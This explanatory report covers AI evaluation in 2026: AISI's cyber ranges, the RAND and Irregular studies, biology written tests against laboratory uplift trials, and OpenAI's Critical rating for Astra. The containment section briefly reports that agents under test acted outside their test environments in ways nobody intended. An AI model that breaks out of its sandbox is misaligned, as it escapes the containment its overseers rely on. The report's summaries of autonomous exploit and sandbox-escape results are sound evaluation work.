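AISI's first two ranges are The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. The Last Ones, which AISI used in its token-budget tests, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from a first survey of the network to full control of it. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the equipment that runs a plant.

The Last Ones takes an expert about 20 hours, which is longer than any task in AISI's puzzle suite. But a real attack can take an expert weeks or months, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*.

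In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without human help, according to TechInformed's summary. The systems ran irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple errors.

That assessment was soon out of date. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the new Anthropic model had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The same model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The lower success rate on the range is consistent with linking steps being difficult in itself, although the range and the puzzles also differ in other ways.

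Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. Most of the improvement came from three attempts in which Mythos Preview completed every step. Those three account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps, and the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Complete attempts also matter most to an attacker. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one full takeover.

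As on the puzzles, newer models gained more from larger token budgets. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o's capability curve in AISI's tests on The Last Ones flattens early, while the newest models' curves climb steeply past one million tokens. AISI let most models use up to 100 million tokens but stopped the two oldest, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, at 10 million. For four of the others, it had only five attempts at the full budget, so small differences between those models may be due to chance.

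AISI wrote in April that Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues later classified its progress as having levelled off.

Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower in April. AISI warned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the agent had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems. When a range's steps are linked, testers can't measure how well an agent handles a late step until it gets through the earlier ones. Isolated tasks are better for this, since a tester can start the agent at the industrial equipment.

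In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model). Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The increase from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be luck. If the two versions were equally good and completed nine of their 20 attempts between them, the newer one would still lead by at least this much about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is clearer, because no model had completed that range before, including the earlier version, which had failed it in April, about a month before.

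Other developers' models soon completed ranges too. AISI lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the second model to complete one, and by July the open-weight Kimi K3 had completed The Last Ones in one of 10 attempts.

### Zero Energy

AISI predicted in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they would no longer reveal differences between the strongest models. It then made several harder ranges, with advice from the British government's authority on computer security, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest is Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way through.

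AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. It worked with SpecterOps, a security firm, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI published results for three OpenAI models on December 1, 2026:

| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
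|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra also started a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped it, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains. Twelve successes out of twelve show, with 95% confidence, that the model's success rate under these conditions is at least 78%, but they don't prove that it always succeeds.

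GPT-5.6 Sol's failures make the other results more informative, because the older model would probably have found any obvious mistake in the range that a capable agent could exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol had done nearly as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of Irregular's single tasks, so Zero Energy separated two models that those tasks barely distinguished.

The range was saturated the first time AISI used it on the two newer models, which differed only in time and cost. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI can still use the range, which took five months of work, to check whether a weaker model is catching up, but not to measure how far the strongest models have progressed.

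The agents also did more than apply known tools to a familiar kind of weakness. Constantin reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, none of which AISI had seen in its ranges before.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* provides a useful check on these results because it tests models on real products, including phones, databases and online services, with their normal defences in place. Irregular plants no flaws and doesn't tell the model where to look. It reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software. But neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, and Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not yet attack fully hardened targets.

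This is compatible with the Zero Energy results. AISI's network follows many recommended practices, but such a network can still have an unplanned route through it. "Hardened" covers a wide range of security levels, so a model that defeats one hardened system can't necessarily defeat them all.

It is also difficult to predict which targets a model will find hard. Irregular sorted its challenges by predicted difficulty, yet GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of those rated hard and only 30% of those rated medium. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. The models' failure on the hardest group is therefore better evidence of a limit than the difficulty label alone, but the ratings are a poor basis for predicting when models will overcome that limit.

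### What the ranges still make easier

The Last Ones has a planted route, so success there shows that a model can follow a long attack to its end but gives little evidence of how many real networks it could take over. The Zero Energy results largely overcome this limitation, because the agents found routes that AISI had not intentionally provided.

However, the agents' head start in Zero Energy came from a configuration error that gave them unintended access to internal systems. The results therefore can't show that the models could have broken in from outside, and they may overstate how often and how quickly the models would solve the range as AISI designed it. They do show that a model that already has some access can take over a better-secured network without human help. This is worrying in itself, because an attacker can get the initial access in other ways, such as by buying a stolen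 password. The comparison between the models is also still valid if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start.

The tests measured what the models can do with their safeguards off, and AISI says the results don't reflect how the models behave in public use. The results don't show that any ChatGPT user can take over a company network. They are more relevant to someone who steals a model, gets around its safeguards or waits for an open-weight model of similar ability.

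Epoch AI discusses a related argument from sceptics, who noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks but didn't lead to a catastrophe when it launched. This is a reasonable objection to treating a high score as a forecast of harm, because harm also depends on safeguards, defenders and attackers' motives. It is weak evidence that the score is a poor measure of ability.

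The lack of active defenders leaves the most doubt, and it is why AISI couldn't say in April whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Zero Energy is better secured, but it also had no defenders to respond to the attack. An agent can take as long as it needs to get past fixed security controls, while a defender might cut off its access after the first suspicious action.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took more than 15 hours, which would give an alert security team time to react, though its fastest took just over five. In Irregular's single tasks, avoiding detection was the only category in which GPT-6 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor, and it failed nearly half the time. The improvement on undefended ranges may therefore be larger than it would be against an organisation that watches its network closely.

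Many organisations don't have defenders watching their networks around the clock, and for them a test without defenders is more realistic. If an attack starts on a Friday evening, it may have the whole weekend before anyone looks at the logs. The NCSC responded to the results by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

### RAND's comparison with novices

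RAND, an American research organisation, reached a similar conclusion about defenders after rerunning one of its own tests. The original test, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), examined whether AI helped people solve capture-the-flag challenges. The participants included novices and technical users, some with a background in security. They had eight hours and access to the best chatbots of August 2025. The researchers found no statistically significant benefit from AI, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges.

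In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only to deal with unresponsive processes.

The models in the later study were newer and could act for themselves. In the first study, a person had to decide what to ask the chatbot, carry out its advice and tell it what had happened. The novice was in effect the scaffold, and probably a poor one. RAND's results don't show how much of the improvement came from newer models rather than from removing this bottleneck. But they show that the first study's reassuring result applied only to people using chatbots and no longer described what a novice could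 do with AI.

The second study probably made the agents look slightly too good, because one agent found and used progress that a different agent had left behind on the same target, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning about real systems that their owners haven't fully cleaned up after an attack. It also means the agent's run was not independent of the earlier one, so its time and cost underestimate what an attack on an untouched system would take.

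A novice would still need a target and a way around any safeguards, and no one was defending the challenges. Sperisen and colleagues therefore argue that testers need to add defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. Capture-the-flag tasks are close to saturation, and the team expected undefended ranges to become saturated too. They also point out that AI may be helping defenders, which a test with only an attacker doesn't measure. If both sides improve, the attacker's rising score could greatly exaggerate the change in real risk.

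Such tests are more complicated and expensive, and their results depend on the defenders' skill. A model might fail against an expert team and succeed against an overworked one, so testers would have to report who was defending the network and with what equipment. Human defenders also get tired and learn from one attack to the next, which makes it hard to give two models the same opposition.

Several groups have started to add defences to their tests. CyScenarioBench includes monitoring tools that react, and *PACEbench*, another hacking benchmark, has separate scenarios for single flaws, chains of flaws and defended systems. Researchers have also tried AI agents as defenders. These are cheaper than human experts, can defend any number of runs, and make the test harder as their underlying models improve. But an attacking model's score could then fall from one year to the next just because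 the defending model had improved. To measure a trend, testers would need to keep an old defender as well as adding new ones.

### Realism and containment

The more closely a hacking test resembles a real attack, the more damage an agent can do if it goes beyond its task. AISI used to give agents open internet access because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. It also switched off safeguards to measure the models' full ability. AISI's *Incident Report* describes both choices as common practice in the field. Both make under-elicitation less likely, but they also remove barriers between the agent and the outside world.

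In the summer of 2026, agents that AISI and several AI companies were testing acted outside their test environments in ways nobody had intended.

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, it resumed most testing after tightening its controls on internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs tests. Open internet access is no longer the default, and testers have to justify any exception. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

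AISI also committed to checking that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. The configuration error in Zero Energy suggests that this is hard to do for a large network, even one that outside experts have reviewed.

### Does removing internet access lower the scores?

Without internet access, an agent can't download an unfamiliar program it needs or look up an error message it doesn't recognise, as a real attacker could. The loss might be small if the testers install the right software in advance. Palisade's agent did almost as well on beginner puzzles without its extra tools, but it is harder to predict what an agent will need in a 20-hour attack on a network.

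Internet access can also inflate scores, because an agent may find a published solution, and restricting it makes results on public puzzles more trustworthy. AISI's ranges are private, so this benefit is probably small there. If the restriction affects scores at all, it more likely lowers them.

The restriction didn't prevent a very strong model from succeeding. Constantin gives the dates of GPT-6.2 Astra's tests as November 10 to 13, more than a month after AISI announced the new rules, and the model still solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs. Internet access couldn't have improved that score, though it might have made the attacks faster or cheaper. The agents also tended to build and repair their own tools, perhaps because they were more capable than earlier models, because they couldn't download what they wanted, or both.

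The restriction matters more when a task is near the limit of what a model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. If it ran without internet access, it might have failed some of those attempts because it lacked a tool that an attacker using the same model would have. The failures would then be weaker evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol can't take over such a network, though they would still be good evidence that the newer models are more capable, provided all three models worked under the same restrictions.

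Internet access was standard in AISI's hacking tests until the summer, so a new model's score on The Last Ones isn't directly comparable with scores from April and May. A more capable model could get the same score as an earlier one if losing internet access offset its improvement.

AISI could measure the effect by running the same model on the same range with and without access, under close monitoring. A model that succeeds about half the time would work best, since its score could rise or fall. The comparison would need many runs, because with only ten attempts in each condition, even a fall from six successes to three could easily be chance.

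A safer way to restore some of the lost realism is to put copies of common tools, manuals and software packages on a local server inside the test environment, where the agent can download them. This wouldn't replace everything on the internet, and the testers would have to guess what the agent might need. If an agent fails, the testers can check its record for requests that the server couldn't meet. If it repeatedly tried to fetch the same missing program, the restriction may have caused the failure, and the testers can add the program and rerun the test.

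## Biology: written tests compared with laboratory trials

A hacking agent can carry out the attack it plans because the whole attack happens on a computer. Even when a model gives good advice about virology, somebody still has to do the laboratory work. In most of the hacking cases, the first test made models look too weak, but a simplified biology test may make them look more useful to an attacker than they are. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists who took a written test of laboratory problem-solving. That summer, o3 and other leading models made no clear difference to whether beginners could complete a series of laboratory tasks.

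### Why developers rely on written questions

A developer often has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and a laboratory trial takes much longer. A co-author of the 2025 trial, writing for METR (2026), says the trial took four people more than a year, including the time to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval and recruit 153 participants. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

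Laboratory trials don't always cost more than written tests. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the best-known written virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. But people have to repeat the laboratory work to test another model.

Practical tests can also be hazardous. The trial's organisers used non-pathogenic materials and broke the biological connection between the tasks, but they still needed a secure laboratory and safety training for everyone.

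### How testers build and check a question set

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, describe how AISI does this. AISI mostly uses open-ended questions, because a model can sometimes get a multiple-choice question right by ruling out the wrong options. The work has five parts:

- Questions: the writers decide who would be asking and try to include the misconceptions that such a person might have. A common mistake is to write something that sounds like an exam.
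- Marking guidance: the writers define correct, partly correct and incorrect answers. People or models then try the questions, and the writers revise both questions and guidance, usually two or three times.
- Elicitation: testers look for the prompts and tools that work best for each model. They typically collect five answers to each question and average the grades.
- Grading: a language model marks the answers. To check it on a new model, experts typically mark 50 of that model's answers themselves. Agreement is usually between 0.75 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.
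- Human comparison: people answer the same questions. AISI found that paying a fee per answer and a bonus for correct ones could backfire, because some people typed a quick wrong answer to a hard question and moved on.

Careless human answers can make a model look better than it is, because they lower the score it has to beat. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen also say that a full assessment would always combine written questions with longer tasks, randomised trials or both.

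### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a group that works on preventing pandemics, published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their laboratory experience. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with images.

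In the usual format, a question lists four to ten statements, and the solver must select exactly the true ones to get any credit. This makes guessing nearly useless but also makes scores look low. Someone who judges each of seven statements correctly 80% of the time, independently, gets the whole question right only about 21% of the time (0.8^7). At 91% per statement, this rises to about 52%.

The virologists in the comparison group averaged 22.1%, although SecureBio had given each of them questions from their own areas of expertise. They had not written or reviewed those questions, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. These are their score and some of the models' scores:

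| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own fields | 22.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% |
| o3 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, before release (April 2026) | 52.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 57.4% |

SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 and found that it was the second model, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outscore every expert who had taken the test. Anthropic ran its own test of Mythos Preview, gave the model search tools and reported the best result from several versions of it. Some of the five-point difference between the two models' scores may therefore be due to elicitation.

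SecureBio has since revised the test. On the 107 text-only questions in the July 2026 version, experts scored 21.1%, and the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection's own open-weight model, Beam, scored 52%. Anyone can therefore download a model that scored far higher than the experts on these questions.

Written tests can also underestimate a model. Some models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template, and the grading program would have treated their answers as missing if Reflection AI hadn't corrected for it. Refusals are a bigger problem. On a related test about more dangerous viruses, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Counting those refusals as wrong answers could understate what the models know.

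It's less clear what a high score means. SecureBio interprets the results as showing that models are surprisingly good at identifying expert consensus, and that individual experts are worse at this than it had expected. The low human score could also mean that some official answers are disputable. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the official answer, and it acknowledges that experts may stop being a reliable standard. It also says that the test doesn't measure how hazardous a model is, because the test covers standard methods that researchers use every day.

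### What an uplift trial measures

In an uplift trial, some people attempt a task with AI and others attempt it without, and the difference between the groups is the result. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express it as a ratio:

U = performance with AI / performance without AI

A U of 1 means AI made no difference, and a U of 5 means people did five times as well with it. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that AI has given people a new ability. They also recommend a third group in which the AI works alone, because people may only be passing on what the model would have produced without them.

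The VCT compares a model with experts, while an uplift trial compares people who have the model with similar people who don't. A model could beat every expert on the written test and still have a U of 1, if people fail at the task for reasons that advice can't fix.

### Active Site's laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The research group Active Site ran it over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours each. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. The organisers then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers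 switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

Five laboratory tasks together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants knew the goals but got no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

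Hong and colleagues had decided in advance that the main result would be the share of participants who completed all three core tasks:

| Result | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| The core task with the most successes | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| The same task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times its original level. Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant, and that comparison excludes the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions.

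The secondary results mostly favour AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and finished the core task with the highest success rate about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

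The trial had too few successes to detect a modest benefit. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the success rate observed in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

However, the trial is good evidence against a very large effect. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect that might matter for safety, which is well above the upper limit of 2.62. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold effect in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The trial therefore gives some reassurance about beginners using mid-2025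 models, but it doesn't show that those models were no help.

### Later trials with newer models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete plan for producing a virus that is difficult to make but already described in published work. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

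Participants with Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those with Claude Opus 4.6, and did significantly better than people with only the internet. But even the best plan had two critical errors, and Anthropic says that experts would still find a perfect plan difficult to carry out.

These plans suggest that part of the gap arises in planning, before any laboratory work. Mythos Preview scored far above the expert average on the VCT, yet the biologists it helped still couldn't write a workable plan. Answering separate questions well doesn't guarantee a sound plan, just as solving isolated hacking puzzles doesn't guarantee a complete attack on a network.

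Anthropic also had the model write five plans as an agent, without a biologist. These averaged 4.0 critical errors, about the same as the plans people had written with its help. The small difference means little with groups of five and 12, but the similar averages suggest that the errors didn't come mainly from people using the model badly.

Other recent studies have tested AI output in laboratory experiments without using beginners. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) found that every agent they tested beat the median expert on three computer-based biology tasks. One task was to write a program for a laboratory robot, and programs by OpenAI's o4-mini-high worked in three real experiments. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 shows a breakthrough in wet lab biology*, OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio tested whether GPT-5 could improve a laboratory procedure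 over several rounds of real experiments, and reported promising results. These experiments show that a model's ideas can work in practice, but they don't show whether a beginner could carry them out.

### Possible reasons for the gap

Beginners may lack hands-on skill that a chatbot can't teach. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that some techniques are easier to learn by watching. But a lack of hands-on skill can't be the whole explanation. Experts had expected one core task to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. AI also helped more clearly with that task than with any other core task.

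Participants had much more trouble with a task in which they needed the models to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials. The models often got these wrong, and the AI group requested the correct materials about as often as the internet group. The problem was the models' advice rather than the participants' manual skill. The VCT wouldn't necessarily reveal this problem because SecureBio left general molecular biology out of the test, so a high score reflects only some of the knowledge that the participants needed.

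Beginners may also ask the wrong questions or fail to notice wrong answers. Experts wrote the VCT's questions in technical language and included the relevant details, but a beginner may not know which details matter. Anthropic's expert testers said that Mythos Preview helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that this might be partly an illusion, since people are bad at spotting errors outside their own field.

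Still, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet, according to a study cited in the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The review suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

Weak elicitation is a related possibility. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have used images to help diagnose problems. The heaviest user consumed 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks. AISI's hacking agents can use more than that in a single attempt, though the two kinds of use aren't directly comparable.

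Hong and colleagues could compare heavier and lighter users of the models on only one task, and the heavier users did no better. That counts against the idea that people just needed to use the models more. But participants who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide any benefit of heavier use. The quality of their questions might also have mattered more than the number.

The trial's models were out of date by the time its results appeared in February 2026, which is a good reason not to apply the results to current models. But the models' age can't explain the gap between how well those models did on written tests and what beginners could do with them in the laboratory, because o3 was available throughout the trial and had already outscored most virologists on the VCT.

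### A trial is also a simplified test

Like hacking tests, Active Site's trial simplifies the real task, and its simplifications bias the result in both directions. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, ready supplies and separate tasks, some of them easier than the real work. An attacker would have to find the materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps together. But participants also worked alone for four hours a day, couldn't study the tasks at home and couldn't ask anyone for help. An attacker with more time and a stronger motive could get around all these limits.

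The trial may also have under-elicited the models, which METR's article lists among the main reasons for caution. The results of an uplift trial depend on both what a model can do and how well participants use it, and many participants may be slow to learn to use it well. Hong and colleagues likewise warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with better software built around the models.

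In RAND's hacking studies, newer models working as agents quickly solved challenges on which chatbots had given people no significant benefit. An equally sudden change seems less likely in biology, because an agent can't handle physical materials by itself. Laboratory robots could reduce that obstacle, but Active Site's trial didn't include any.

METR's article proposes running laboratory trials about every six months to check what the written test scores mean, while developers keep using written tests for each new model. The proposal relies on developers being able to strengthen safeguards if a trial reveals a problem, so it offers little protection against open-weight models, some of which already score far above experts on the VCT.

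Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that, between trials, researchers use past results to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and run another trial when the prediction looks worrying. To fit a formula for these predictions, researchers need results from many trials of comparable work with models of different strengths, so one large trial with nine successful participants is far from enough.

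### What system cards did in 2026

Developers still report written scores in 2026, but they no longer rely on them alone. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined the VCT with expert probing, uplift trials and longer tasks for agents. It dropped the tests that Claude Opus 4.5 had already saturated, and said it was supporting longer studies of laboratory skill. It still counted any VCT score at or above the expert average of 22.1% as notable. Opus 4.6 had already scored more than twice that, so passing this mark can't show whether a newer model is more dangerous.

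More than a dozen specialists probed Mythos Preview and rated it from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could offer. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. The specialists praised its ability to summarise research, but said that it tended towards needlessly complicated approaches and often failed to challenge bad ideas.

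OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities at the highest reasoning setting. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says this gives an upper bound on the models' capabilities, but under its own framework such results are a lower bound. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by the outside tester SecureBio, describes three approaches to measuring capability, including written questions and tasks for agents.

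The main concern has also moved from beginners to experts. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known biological and chemical weapons. It judged that the model hadn't yet crossed its threshold for new ones, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 focused on whether the model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work, according to a September review by MCNAIR. Active Site's results provide little evidence about help for experts, because nobody in the trial was one.

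## OpenAI's Astra: from test results to a declared risk level

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical, the higher of its two levels for hacking ability. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. OpenAI explained its reasoning in stages as the evidence came in, so outsiders can see how much the declared level relied on test scores and how much on judgement.

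### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines risk levels by what a model could do, without specifying test scores. A model is High if it can automate whole hacking operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (those whose owners have added protections against attack), or if it can automate finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The second is that it can devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

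High is meant for models that would make existing kinds of attack much easier to scale up, and Critical for models that could create an unprecedented threat. Critical also requires safeguards during development.

These definitions leave a lot to judgement, because they don't quantify "many" or specify how well protected a "hardened" system must be. OpenAI therefore chooses indicative thresholds in advance, which are test scores that suggest a model may have reached a level. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores alongside other evidence, such as expert assessments, and can ask for deeper study. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations.

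### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High risk level for hacking, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). GPT-5 had scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test that August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76% in November. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High.

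On the night of August 6, after a few days of test results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical risk level for Astra. The next day it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the first public statement about Astra's level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing.

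In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI declared on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later with stronger safeguards, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI had held back a large training run for future versions of Astra after the Hugging Face incident in July, but restarted it on August 28, once new security requirements were in place. The Critical level changed the conditions for developing and releasing Astra more than it delayed either.

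### A perfect score on known flaws

Part of the evidence was a perfect score on a public benchmark introduced in *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. For each flaw, the agent gets the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and has to write an exploit. A program checks for 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. These checks show how far a failed attempt got, which a pass-or-fail test can't do.

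In May 2026, most models still could not reach the top step. With a limit of 300 turns, Claude Mythos Preview reached it on 18 of the 41 flaws in the main set of runs. Of the eight publicly available models, only GPT-5.5 reached it, on one flaw and only in OpenAI's own scaffold. In the standard scaffold, it fell just short on the same flaw.

Less than four months later, Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting that OpenAI tested. OpenAI counts a flaw as fully solved if the model runs its own code in any of five attempts, so the score means that Astra succeeded at least once on every flaw, but not necessarily on every attempt. If the attempts were independent and all the flaws equally hard, a model that succeeded in only 56% of attempts would have a 50% chance of a perfect score.

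OpenAI also thought the score might be inflated, because the flaws were public and Astra could have learned about them in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and used it to run its own code. A remembered flaw is still useful for attacking an outdated browser, but exploiting one is poor evidence that a model can find unknown flaws.

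To exclude memorised answers, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra managed to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote far fewer tokens. This is good evidence that the first result wasn't due only to memory, though Astra may still have drawn on its knowledge of similar older flaws, as a human expert would.

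Both tests give the model known flaws, whereas the first Critical condition is about finding unknown ones. The second test wasn't designed to measure this, but its most relevant result may be that Astra found two flaws nobody had reported and used them in its exploits while working on the 20 it was given.

### Trials on hardened software

OpenAI's experts tested the first condition more directly by asking Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, standard tools and web access. It ran at the highest reasoning setting and could use up to 64 subagents (copies working on parts of the job).

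Astra took 29 hours to break into the browser and escape the sandbox that is supposed to contain such an attack. The experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the released product. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

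These trials are better evidence for Critical than the benchmark scores, because nobody had planted a flaw or told Astra where to look. But they don't settle the question, because two products may not count as "many" systems. There was also some human intervention. The experts gave no technical help, but they had to notice that the first browser was too easy and set a new goal.

Another internal test covered more targets, with 22 hacking challenges based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses to run code, read files and control network traffic. All but one involved a previously unknown flaw. Astra solved 10, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. OpenAI doesn't rely on these components as its only protection, so they may be easier to break than a fully defended system.

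### Did Irregular's results conflict with OpenAI's?

Irregular also tested Astra and found that it scored near the maximum on most single tasks but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. Astra failed all seven challenges in the hardest group.

The browser results show how the two assessments could differ. Irregular switched off the browser's sandbox in one of its tests, and Astra took control of the process that the sandbox normally confines. To take over an ordinary browser, Astra would also have had to escape the sandbox, and it found a way to do so in OpenAI's trial.

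Irregular's tests also had no public internet access, while OpenAI gave Astra web access and a large team of subagents. The targets differed too, and "fully hardened" may be a higher standard than "hardened". Without a common scale, nobody can tell whether the browser and operating system in OpenAI's tests would have counted as fully hardened in Irregular's.

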